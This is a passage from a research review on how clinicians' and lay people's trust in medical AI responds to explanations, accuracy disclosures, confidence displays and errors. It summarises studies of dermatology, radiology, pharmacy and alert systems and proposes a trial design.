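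The model assumes that explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong advice, which is plausible for a system that writes fluently either way. The students' behaviour fits this fairly well. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate each student would have to believe the AI was to justify the change in their points. Without explanations, students acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations raised those figures to 88.2% and 79.2%. So the students gave recommendations too much weight even without explanations, and explanations added three or four percentage points whether the advice was right or wrong.

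Explanations did the most harm when students had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, lowering the share of points they finally gave the correct drug from 35.7% to 21.3%. Explanations helped most when students had started with the wrong answer and the AI was right, raising that share from 74.6% to 88.4%.

Showing the AI's uncertainty protected students from wrong advice less than the researchers had hoped. About half of the students saw the advice as percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When this advice was wrong, adding an explanation reduced the share students gave the correct drug by 6.6 points, to 11.6%. The reduction was only 3.1 points when the AI named a single drug, but those students gave the correct drug just 10.4% even without an explanation. The percentages did protect students from wrong advice, perhaps partly because the second drug was sometimes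 the correct one, but explanations removed most of that protection.

On average, explanations helped. At the effect sizes in the table, they would do more good than harm for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. The paper nevertheless proposes showing them only to weaker clinicians, and estimates that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone saw them. The 4.7 appears to be an average over only the students who would see explanations, about half of the total. If so, the gain averaged over everyone would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from showing explanations to all.

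Khanna and colleagues did not vary the AI's overall accuracy, so they could measure the effect of explanations but not compare it with the effect of a more accurate system. Their participants were students answering exam questions, although the paper often calls them physicians.

### Lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the research behind Columbia's article on misinformed patients. The research later appeared in *Nature Medicine*. In one experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They then saw predictions from an AI that was right on ten of the 12, and could change their answers. Some saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written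 explanation from a language model. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| What accompanied the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations still produced the largest average gain (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone), because the AI was wrong on only two images in 12.

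In a harder task, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in each photograph. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. An AI that was right on about 79% of the images raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The physicians improved most with the prediction alone and least with written explanations, although this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any type of explanation.

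In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains this result by saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. That may be true of some of the physicians, but their initial diagnoses were usually wrong. They started at 11.5% accuracy and had little to lose, so their steady accuracy is weak evidence that they recognised the AI's errors. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment started at 73% and dropped 11 percentage points with a bad model.

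The researchers did compare the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task, which removes the difference in difficulty between the two experiments. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they answered correctly only when the AI was right. But the low starting accuracy distorts this measure too. The AI was wrong on only two or three images per person, and someone who diagnoses 11.5% of images correctly without AI would get all of those wrong about three-quarters of the time. The order effect that Columbia's article mentioned was largest with written explanations, where seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points. This suggests that a fluent explanation can sway even experienced physicians when they haven't yet formed a view.

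Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than with no AI (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08). This could make doctors more willing to ask for a second opinion on the right patients, even if their first diagnosis is no better.

### When explanations have worked as intended

Other experiments with clinicians have had better results. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Ten studies measured trust or related attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three. The reviewers interpret these mixed results as a sign that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced trust in error-prone ones, as calibrated trust requires.

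The evidence for the second half of that pattern is thin. In two of the three studies where trust fell, it fell when the AI was explaining wrong advice. The third, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, used only correct advice, so wrong advice could not have caused the fall. Its participants became more accurate even though their attitudes to the system became less favourable. In three other studies in the review, explanations made the effects of wrong advice worse.

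Greater trust in an accurate system is also weak evidence that an explanation helps people judge the system's advice. An explanation that made people follow the AI more often without improving their understanding would still improve their results whenever the AI was better than they were. Khanna and colleagues' students and Xu and colleagues' lay participants both improved on average for this reason. To show that an explanation improves people's judgment, a study has to find that they follow wrong advice less often, or at least no more often, when they see the explanation.

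### Why some explanations expose errors and others hide them

An explanation can expose an error if it contains something the clinician can check against the patient. Suppose a nodule detector mistakenly circles the joint between a rib and the breastbone and reports a dense, rounded spot next to the bone. A radiologist will probably look at the bone and recognise the joint. If the software reports only "suspicious features", the radiologist has another reason to believe it but no specific description to check.

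The explanation must also reflect how the system reached its answer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the AI diagnosed melanoma only if it found at least two specific characteristics of the disease. It listed those it found and marked them on the image. If it listed two and a dermatologist could see that one was absent, the dermatologist would know that the diagnosis did not meet the AI's own criterion. The 116 clinicians trusted the system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when they saw these explanations than when they saw only the AI's diagnosis. They saw the diagnosis alone first, though, so familiarity with the system may have contributed to the increase.

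In Xu and colleagues' study, one model made the diagnosis and a language model then wrote reasons for it. The language model had no independent basis for rejecting the diagnosis, so it cited features of the image as support. When the first model called a harmless but irregular mole melanoma, the language model wrote that one half did not match the other. The description was fair, but it could mislead a lay person, who had no way of knowing that some harmless moles look like this. The researchers found that the language model rarely invented features, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

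Heatmaps usually come from the model that made the diagnosis, but they show only which parts of the image influenced it. A heatmap over the lungs is consistent with either a right or a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia. A heatmap over the bones should raise doubts, yet the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study seem to have missed or misread that warning. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. In this case, that meant knowing that the coloured area had driven the prediction and that a model relying on bone to detect pneumonia had gone wrong. Clinicians without training in these displays might assume that the AI had detected something there that they had not.

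Physicians may also spot an error without using the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while they chose drug doses for a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis. The setting was much like the one in Festor and colleagues' experiment with unsafe doses. A screen showed suggested doses with four explanations, including examples from training data and the features that had supposedly most influenced the AI's suggestions. The researchers had invented both the doses and the explanations.

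Physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the suggestion was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times for unsafe advice and 75 times for safe advice, a difference that the researchers could not distinguish from chance with so few participants. An absurd dose is easy to recognise from the number alone, so physicians had little need for the explanations. They might use them more when the advice is plausible but wrong, which is when they would need the most help.

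The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but those who rated a type of explanation highly did not look at it more than those who rated it lower. A hospital that asks its staff whether they find explanations useful may therefore learn little about whether they use them to check the advice.

People who check an AI's advice may look for evidence rather than an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave participants an AI's recommendation, its explanation and the underlying evidence. Participants who used the explanation more tended to trust the AI more, while those who used the evidence more tended to trust it less, although both associations were small. These results don't show that evidence reduces trust, because distrust sometimes seems to have come first. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check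 what it claimed".

Researchers could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice by changing one and keeping the other the same. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses with an AI's suggestion, and in ten cases the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a false one, made by shuffling the patient's features and their contributions to the dose. If clinicians trust the advice as much with a nonsensical explanation as with a real one, the explanation is reassuring them even when it gives them no useful information.

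### How much of the evidence comes from clinicians

In separate experiments with clinicians, pharmacists and radiographers lost trust in AIs that made mistakes in front of them or performed badly overall, while heatmaps and written explanations had mixed effects on trust and performance. The evidence on whether model errors affect trust more than explanations do comes mainly from Kahr and colleagues' study of lay participants. Jabbour and colleagues varied both the model's quality and the explanation with clinicians, but their main result was diagnostic accuracy, which can't show how trust changed.

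Clinicians in the explanation experiments also had little chance to see how well the AI performed. None of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed considered giving users feedback on performance. Most experiments that did give clinicians feedback compared cases or displays while keeping the AI's overall accuracy the same. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that clinicians would trust an accurate AI without explanations more than an inaccurate AI with good ones.

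Explanations and visible performance may also be hard to separate in practice. If a persuasive explanation leads a clinician to accept a wrong diagnosis, the AI appears more accurate and the clinician trusts it more. In an experiment without feedback, clinicians' trust ratings could therefore seem to closely follow the AI's apparent accuracy, even though the explanations had partly shaped that appearance.

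## Experiments that disclose accuracy, confidence or known weaknesses

An explanation can make a system look more accurate than it is. Disclosure gives clinicians more direct information about its performance, such as how often it is right, its confidence in a particular answer, or where it tends to fail. Many people expect disclosure to limit the loss of trust when the system makes a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from lay people, and it is stronger on how much they trust a system than on whether they trust it when they should.

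A smaller fall in trust isn't necessarily a good result. By the updating benchmark, a clinician told that a system is 75% accurate loses less trust after a few errors than one told it is 95% accurate, but only because their trust started lower. The first clinician ends up with about the right level of trust if the system is 75% accurate, but too little if it is 95% accurate. Experiments therefore need to measure final trust and how people respond to right and wrong advice, as well as how far trust falls.

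### Stating accuracy in advance

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers in the United States to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some participants that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and didn't tell others its accuracy. The figures were true, because the team had built four models of differing accuracy that made the same predictions for these 40 dates. After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

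Before they saw the scores, the 1,994 participants followed the model more often if they had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had been told a lower figure or none. Afterwards the stated figure mattered much less. It accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer in the first half of the experiment, and 1.4% in the second half. People told 60% or 70% generally followed the model about as often as people told nothing, which may reassure manufacturers who worry that an unflattering figure will put users off.

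A later experiment by the same team comes close to directly testing expectation violation. The researchers told 1,042 people that the model was 50% or 90% accurate. It then scored 55%, 80% or 100% on the first 20 dates, and everyone saw identical predictions for the last 20. People who had seen the model do better followed it more, whichever figure they had been told. If disappointment did a lot of extra damage, people told 90% and shown 55% should have trusted the model less than people told 50% and shown 55%. Instead, the higher stated accuracy increased trust at every level of observed accuracy.

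Some results suggested that people were disappointed when the model fell short of its promised accuracy. In a smaller experiment, participants promised 60% accuracy and those promised 90% became indistinguishable once they had seen the model score 55%. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues also found that people tended to trust the model more after learning that it had outscored them, except when it had done much worse than promised.

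Among lay people, a low accuracy figure reduced trust at the start and left it lower or unchanged after errors. A high figure protected trust, even when the model's later performance didn't justify it. Whether either figure improves calibration depends on whether it holds for the cases at hand. A figure from the manufacturer's test data may not hold in a hospital with older scanners or sicker patients, and staff will take longer to notice this if they believe the figure.

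People seem to give an overall accuracy figure more weight than the model's confidence in a single answer. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed lay people both. The model's confidence affected how accurate they thought it was, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed it.

Preparing people for errors can also make them more willing to accept a system. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half of the time. Techniques that prepared users for its mistakes, such as an indicator of its accuracy, significantly increased acceptance, but the study doesn't show that people used the assistant more wisely. Two versions with the same accuracy also got very different ratings, depending on whether they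 mostly avoided false alarms or misses.

People sometimes know how accurate an AI is and still reject its good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 people that an AI was about 76% accurate at a type of visual puzzle. The participants solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answers, so they rejected a lot of good advice from a system about twice as accurate as they were. Dermatologists did the same in a study by Küper and colleagues. They knew that their AI was right about 80% of the time, but they switched to its correct answer in only 10% of the cases they had first got wrong.

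### Disclosing where a system fails

A clinician can't tell from a single accuracy figure which answers to doubt. Under the FDA's non-binding 2024 transparency principles, manufacturers should describe a device's performance and limitations, including known biases and gaps in the data behind it. The EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to state the systems' accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which they may fail. Under the original timetable, this requirement applies from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028.

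There is good reason to think such details could limit the fall in trust. Suppose chest X-ray software is right on 98% of ordinary images and 68% of blurred ones, which make up a tenth of all images, so its overall accuracy is 95%. The software then gets two blurred images wrong. A radiographer who knows only the overall figure, and treats it as if it came from 20 cases, should lower their estimate to 86%. A colleague who knows both detailed figures, and treats each as if it came from 20 cases, should lower the estimate for blurred images from 68% to 62% and leave the other unchanged. The colleague's overall estimate falls only to 94%, because the errors were of a kind they already expected.

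The disclosure protects trust only against the errors it predicted. If the software had failed on two ordinary images instead, the colleague's estimate would have dropped to 87%, almost as far as the radiographer's. After a good disclosure, clinicians should therefore lose little trust when they see a predicted error and more when they see an unexpected one.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay people respond to this kind of information. In the study, 418 people in the UK judged an AI that examines photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Each participant saw 15 cases, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score that indicated how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had influenced the model. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy.

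Five groups received different introductions to the system. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups each saw two examples, with the AI confident in both, in neither or in only one. The last group saw one confident and one unconfident example, and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the AI's answer a great deal.

Warning people about this weakness had a modest effect. The warned group's case ratings differed from those of the group that saw no examples, but the two groups' scores on a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole didn't differ reliably after the researchers controlled for general willingness to trust AI. The warned group's trust ratings also didn't differ reliably from those of the groups that saw examples without the warning. Because the warned group received the most information, the experiment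 can't separate the effect of admitting a weakness from the effect of a fuller introduction. Showing confident or unconfident examples made no difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they heard beforehand. In their analysis of calibration, the set of 15 cases explained on average about 31% of the variation in trust, and the introduction added about 3%. But the researchers measured calibration mostly as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's set. If everyone had given the same rating, the distance would still have differed between sets because the AI did better on some than on others. In the raw trust ratings, the difference was much smaller, with the case set explaining 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

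Participants never found out which predictions were right, and their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. The study therefore tests whether warnings change trust, but doesn't show whether they limit the loss of trust after people recognise an error.

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, and one wanted to know, about the AI, "the range of what it's good and not good at". It would be useful to know whether radiologists who are told which findings an AI handles poorly check those findings more carefully.

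### Showing confidence case by case

A confidence display can help if it shows lower confidence when the system is wrong. The best evidence from clinicians comes from the pill-checking trial with 30 pharmacists, half of whom saw a chart of the AI's certainty. The AI made 50 slightly different predictions for each photograph, and the chart showed the spread of their probabilities. A solid green bar meant the predictions agreed, while a wide spread of colours meant low certainty.

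With the chart, trust fell further when the AI approved a wrong drug and rose further when it approved a right one. When the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug, however, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart and fell among those who had it. The chart showed a wide spread for 16 of these 22 bottles, and one pharmacist said that the colours made them "even less trusting of the AI tool". Showing uncertainty about a correct answer can therefore make an AI seem less reliable.

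At the end of the session, pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more than those without it. Kim and colleagues report the difference as significant (p = .04), but they used a one-sided test, which assumes that the chart could only raise trust. A two-sided test would give about .07. The final rating was probably higher because 60 of the 100 bottles were correct approvals with a solid green bar, which gave pharmacists who lost more trust after the AI's worst mistakes many further chances to regain it.

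The table shows how the same pharmacists acted on this trust. Its figures come from applying the rates Lester and colleagues report to the 24 wrongly filled and 76 correctly filled bottles in each session.

| Pharmacist's mistakes per 100 bottles | No AI | AI recommendation | AI recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong drug | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Rejected the right drug | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

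With the chart, pharmacists let about half as many wrong drugs through but rejected more correct bottles. They followed about 14% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 19% without the chart, and about 95% of its right advice, compared with 97%. They were also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per bottle than pharmacists who saw only the recommendation, depending on the type of advice. This trade-off is probably worthwhile in a pharmacy, because a needless recheck does much less harm than sending a patient home with the wrong pills.

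The chart's effect is better described as caution than as improved calibration. Among bottles that the AI correctly approved, pharmacists with the chart rejected about 6%, compared with 1% for those without it, although the chart was solid green every time. Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong and made them generally wary. Chance differences between two groups of 15 people could also explain some of this. The pharmacists with the chart were about seven years younger on average, and their advantage on bottles the AI wrongly approved was two decisions, with 25 correct out of 30 against 23.

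A confidence display helps least with the errors that clinicians most need to catch, such as the wrong drugs that the pharmacists' AI approved with high certainty. Clinicians can also misunderstand what the confidence score refers to. One AI developer interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong warned that "a confidence score doesn't guarantee the heatmap location is correct".

How much it helps to show a probability also depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 lay people visual puzzles and an AI that was right on six of every ten. People who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, and people who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2%, though this difference could have been due to chance. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people with written explanations got 72.5% right, while people with probabilities got 47%, about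 the same as people who saw only the AI's answer. Reading a scan is more like the puzzles, and working through a patient's history is more like the logic questions, so hospitals may need different displays for different systems.

The warning cues about ChatGPT described earlier improved clinicians' decisions most clearly, but physicians saw the general and case-by-case cues together, so it is hard to say which helped.

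### Asking physicians to judge the AI for themselves

Prompting clinicians to consider whether the AI is right might bring the same benefit without publishing any figures. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. For each of 20 written cases, the physicians saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and had three minutes to name up to three of their own. Half of them also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list, which it was in ten of the cases.

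Asking physicians whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis did not improve their accuracy. Those who answered the question made the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The question didn't help because physicians often failed to notice when the right diagnosis was missing. They recognised that it was on the list 87% of the time, but noticed its absence only 36% of the time. They answered yes for about three-quarters of the lists, although only half contained the right diagnosis.

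The question may have raised physicians' opinion of the AI. Asked afterwards how accurate they would expect its lists to be, those who had answered the question gave a typical figure of 72.5%, and the others gave 45%. The AI's lists had contained the right diagnosis in 45.1% of the 381 cases from which the researchers drew the test. With ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the question improved calibration.

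Physicians whose judgement of the list was correct made far more correct diagnoses (54.5% against 20.8%). Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that better calibration could improve diagnosis. The causation could equally run the other way, because a physician who knows the diagnosis can look for it on the list. The participants had no information about the AI's accuracy. The researchers plan to provide it in a larger trial, along with alerts when a physician trusts the AI too much or too little.

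### Explaining, apologising and correcting after an error

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that explaining a system's errors limits the loss of trust.

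Explaining the aid's mistakes raised trust and reliance even when the aid didn't deserve them. Kim and colleagues' paper on AI that corrects a course adviser cites the study as evidence that information about a system's limits helps people avoid both too much and too little reliance. The study supports that claim for reliable aids, but with unreliable ones, a plausible reason for the mistakes seems to have led people to excuse them.

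A hospital can reduce this risk by explaining the tool's errors specifically enough for clinicians to check the explanation. If a manufacturer says that its nodule detector mistook the joint between a rib and the breastbone for a nodule, radiologists know to discount circles around that joint and can check whether the explanation fits the next false positive. A statement that "image quality affects performance" fits almost any error, so it doesn't help them decide which circles to discount.

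Researchers have studied machine apologies mainly with robots. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. None of the four responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial did worst. Apologies suit a rare, serious failure better than the everyday errors of clinical software. A radiologist who dismisses five false marks on every scan would benefit more from an update that removed one of them than from an apology for each.

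In the course-adviser experiment described earlier, trust in the adviser fell even when an AI caught the adviser's mistake. The fall looked smallest when the AI monitored the session automatically and largest when there was no AI, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The adviser was human, so the experiment bears on AI errors only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a hospital shouldn't expect a second system that catches the first one's mistakes to repair trust in the first.

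Good performance after an error may do more than disclosure to restore trust. Kim and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and later corrective interactions partly restored it.

Letting people adjust the output also makes them more willing to use a system they know is imperfect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants change an algorithm's forecasts, in some cases only slightly. These participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm than people who could not change its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The amount they were allowed to change made little difference, so a little control seems to have been enough.

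Letting people adjust an algorithm's advice is the only measure taken after an error that both preserved use of the algorithm and improved results, but the improvement depended on the algorithm being better than the people. Clinicians can usually adjust advice already because the decision is theirs, so the result matters more for systems that only let them accept or reject it. Physicians might be more likely to keep using a dosing tool if they could change 20 mg to 18 mg than if they could only accept or reject the dose.

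### Help that depends on the clinician's trust

All these measures are the same for every user, whether they trust the system too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, changed what the AI showed according to how much each person trusted it. In part of their study, doctors recruited online diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. They gave an answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct diagnosis, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, and its confidence matched its accuracy.

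Even with accurate confidence figures and feedback after every case, the doctors' trust affected whether they accepted the AI's diagnosis. When they initially disagreed with the AI and it was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

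The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its diagnosis whenever trust was 4 or lower, and reasons why it might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. Across the doctors and two groups of lay people who answered science questions, the supporting reasons reduced rejection of correct advice at low trust by 13% to 31%, and the reasons for doubt reduced acceptance of wrong advice at high trust by 10% to 23%. In both cases, people also made more correct final decisions. Showing doctors the supporting reasons every time, regardless of trust, lowered their accuracy.

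Of the measures tested with clinicians, this one has the strongest evidence of improving the calibration of reliance, because it increased reliance on correct advice more than on wrong advice. Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Users who received supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and in a separate test with lay people, a ten-second pause alone reduced over-reliance when trust was high. The method also requires knowing how much the clinician trusts the AI at each moment. Srinivasan and Thomason asked after every case, which would be impractical on a ward, and their attempts to infer trust from behaviour were not accurate enough to replace the question.

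### Withholding weak predictions

A hospital could also keep clinicians from seeing some AI errors. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested "auditor" models, which check each prediction from a clinical AI and hide it if it is very uncertain or likely to be wrong. They used emergency department records from Nashville and Boston. One task was to predict at arrival which patients would soon need intensive care or die, and the other was to predict at discharge which would return within 30 days.

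The researchers simulated clinicians' responses to the AI by applying rules to decisions that clinicians had recorded, so no clinicians took part. The simulated clinicians always accepted the AI's prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for other patients. They changed an assessment only to a more serious one.

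The table gives results for the Nashville hospital. The score measures how well the predictions rank patients by risk, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

| | At arrival | At discharge |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians alone** | 0.772 | 0.905 |
| **AI alone** | 0.868 | 0.814 |
| **Clinicians who see every prediction** | 0.796 | 0.814 |
| **Clinicians with weak predictions hidden** | 0.773 to 0.784 | 0.905 to 0.914 |

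Hiding the AI's predictions helped at discharge, where clinicians performed better than the AI. It did harm at arrival, where the AI performed better and the auditor withheld useful advice. At the Boston hospital, clinicians did best at discharge with no AI.

The simulation can't show how hiding likely mistakes would affect trust, because it didn't model clinicians' trust. Hiding them would leave clinicians with a better impression of the AI than its full record deserves. They would probably trust the remaining predictions more, which would be justified as long as the auditor works. Brown and colleagues worry that if patients or clinical practice change, the auditor may start to let bad predictions through, and clinicians who have learned that every visible prediction is reliable would be poorly prepared to question them. They also point out that people may ignore a prediction that appears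 only some of the time.

### The trial that would test the claim in clinicians

Apparently no experiment with clinicians has compared how much trust falls after an error with and without prior disclosure. The pharmacists saw the chart alongside each recommendation, the Japanese physicians were asked a question rather than given information, and the experiments that varied what participants were told in advance used lay people.

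A suitable trial could ask radiographers to read 60 X-rays with the same software. A third would hear only what the software is for, a third its overall accuracy, and a third both its accuracy and the kinds of image it often gets wrong. Everyone would see the same images in the same order and learn the right answer after each one. The software would make six mistakes, the first after at least 15 correct answers in a row. Three would be on the kinds of image named in the disclosure and three on ordinary images. After each mistake, half of each group would also read a short account of what went wrong.

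The radiographers would rate their trust before and after the disclosure and again after every image. They would also occasionally estimate how many of the next 20 images the software would get right. Researchers could compare these estimates, unlike trust ratings, with the software's real accuracy. Another group would see the same images with no software mistakes, to show how much trust changes without them. Based on the spread of the pharmacists' ratings, the trial would need about 50 people in each group to detect a difference of ten points out of 100, compared with 15 in the pharmacy trial.

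The most important measure would be what the radiographers did after the software made a mistake. If disclosure works as intended, they should respond to a mistake on a blurred image by checking blurred images more carefully, while still accepting correct advice about clear ones. Mistakes on clear images should still lower their trust, regardless of the disclosure. If the informed radiographers kept their trust after both kinds of mistake and accepted more wrong advice as a result, the disclosure would have protected the software's reputation but harmed patients.

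## Hospital systems in use: false alarms, overrides and declining attention

Researchers choose which errors clinicians see in an experiment, but on a hospital ward, which errors they see depends largely on how common the condition is and on the alert threshold, the risk score above which the system notifies staff. Most systems that screen for uncommon conditions produce far more false alarms than misses, and staff notice the false alarms more easily.

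### Why an accurate system sends mostly false alerts

Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have the condition it looks for. It flags 80% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

| | Patient has the condition | Patient doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| **No alert** | 4 | 882 | 886 |
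| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 898 of the 1,000 patients, or about 90%, but 98 of its 114 alerts (86%) are false. A nurse who answers the alerts sees a system that is usually wrong, because nobody notices the 882 patients it correctly did not flag. The four misses may come to light when those patients get worse, but staff will be busy treating them and may not ask why there was no alert.

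A nurse who had heard only that the system was 90% accurate would soon feel misled. Even a nurse who knew that most alerts would be false might be discouraged early on, because there is a 40% chance that the first six alerts will all be false.

A much larger share of the same system's alerts would be right in a unit where 200 of every 1,000 patients had the condition. It would send 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two-thirds would be right. Intensive care staff could therefore trust a system that nurses on a general ward ignore, and both groups would be responding sensibly to the alerts they see.

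The hospital could also raise the alert threshold. If that lifted specificity to 97% and cut sensitivity to 60%, the system would send 41 alerts, of which 12 would be right. The share of correct alerts would double, and staff would probably think the system had improved. But it would miss eight patients instead of four. The hospital can therefore gain staff's trust by reducing the false alarms they see, even as the system misses more patients without their noticing.

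### A CT tool in Brisbane

Naicker and colleagues studied how radiology staff's opinions changed as a large public hospital in Brisbane introduced software that marked possible abnormalities on CT scans but produced many false positives. They held 43 interviews with consultants, registrars (trainee radiologists) and radiographers in the year before the software was introduced, during the eight-week rollout, and in the year afterwards.

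Before the rollout, staff hoped the tool would shorten reporting delays and ease the registrars' workload. One registrar said it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". During the rollout, another described it as "Not very accurate. Just a splatter approach". Staff also complained about the extra images and tables the software added to each scan.

A year later, some consultants used the tool as a second check. One looked for nodules unaided and then compared the results with the software's. Another usually wrote the report before looking at the output and seldom changed the report afterwards. Others had stopped using the tool. One complained that it had circled faeces in the colon, the sort of obvious mistake that damaged trust most in laboratory studies.

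The researchers also counted the barriers and enablers that came up, meaning the things that made the tool harder or easier to adopt.

| Stage | Interviews | Barriers | Enablers | Barriers per interview | Enablers per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before rollout** | 16 | 56 | 18 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| **During rollout** | 9 | 55 | 14 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| **After rollout** | 18 | 82 | 33 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

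The total number of barriers was highest after the rollout, but so was the number of interviews. Barriers per interview peaked during the rollout and then fell, which fits a loss of confidence followed by a partial recovery. The counts are only a rough guide to trust because many barriers concerned matters such as training and image display. Only nine people took part at more than one stage, so the figures mostly compare different people.

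Using the tool as a second check protects radiologists from following its mistakes, but it also gives them few reasons to trust it again. Most of its correct marks will repeat what the radiologist has already found, and these do little to raise trust. The tool is shown to be useful only when it finds something the radiologist missed. Each false mark still requires another look.

Factors besides false positives contributed to the disappointment. Staff had little training. One registrar remembered a single meeting announcing the tool, and a radiographer said that most radiographers weren't told about it. The output was sometimes missing, and its order varied from scanner to scanner. Staff rotated often, so many used the tool too rarely to learn how it behaved. Staffing also improved and the backlog of scans shrank, which made any time the tool saved less valuable. Any of these factors could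 have reduced use of the tool even if it had made fewer mistakes.

Naicker and colleagues conclude that early mistrust persisted even after the tool's performance improved, but their evidence for the improvement is weak. They did not measure the tool's accuracy, and they report that problems with accuracy, reliability and speed remained unresolved after the rollout. Staff who still distrusted the tool a year later may have been reacting to errors it was still making.

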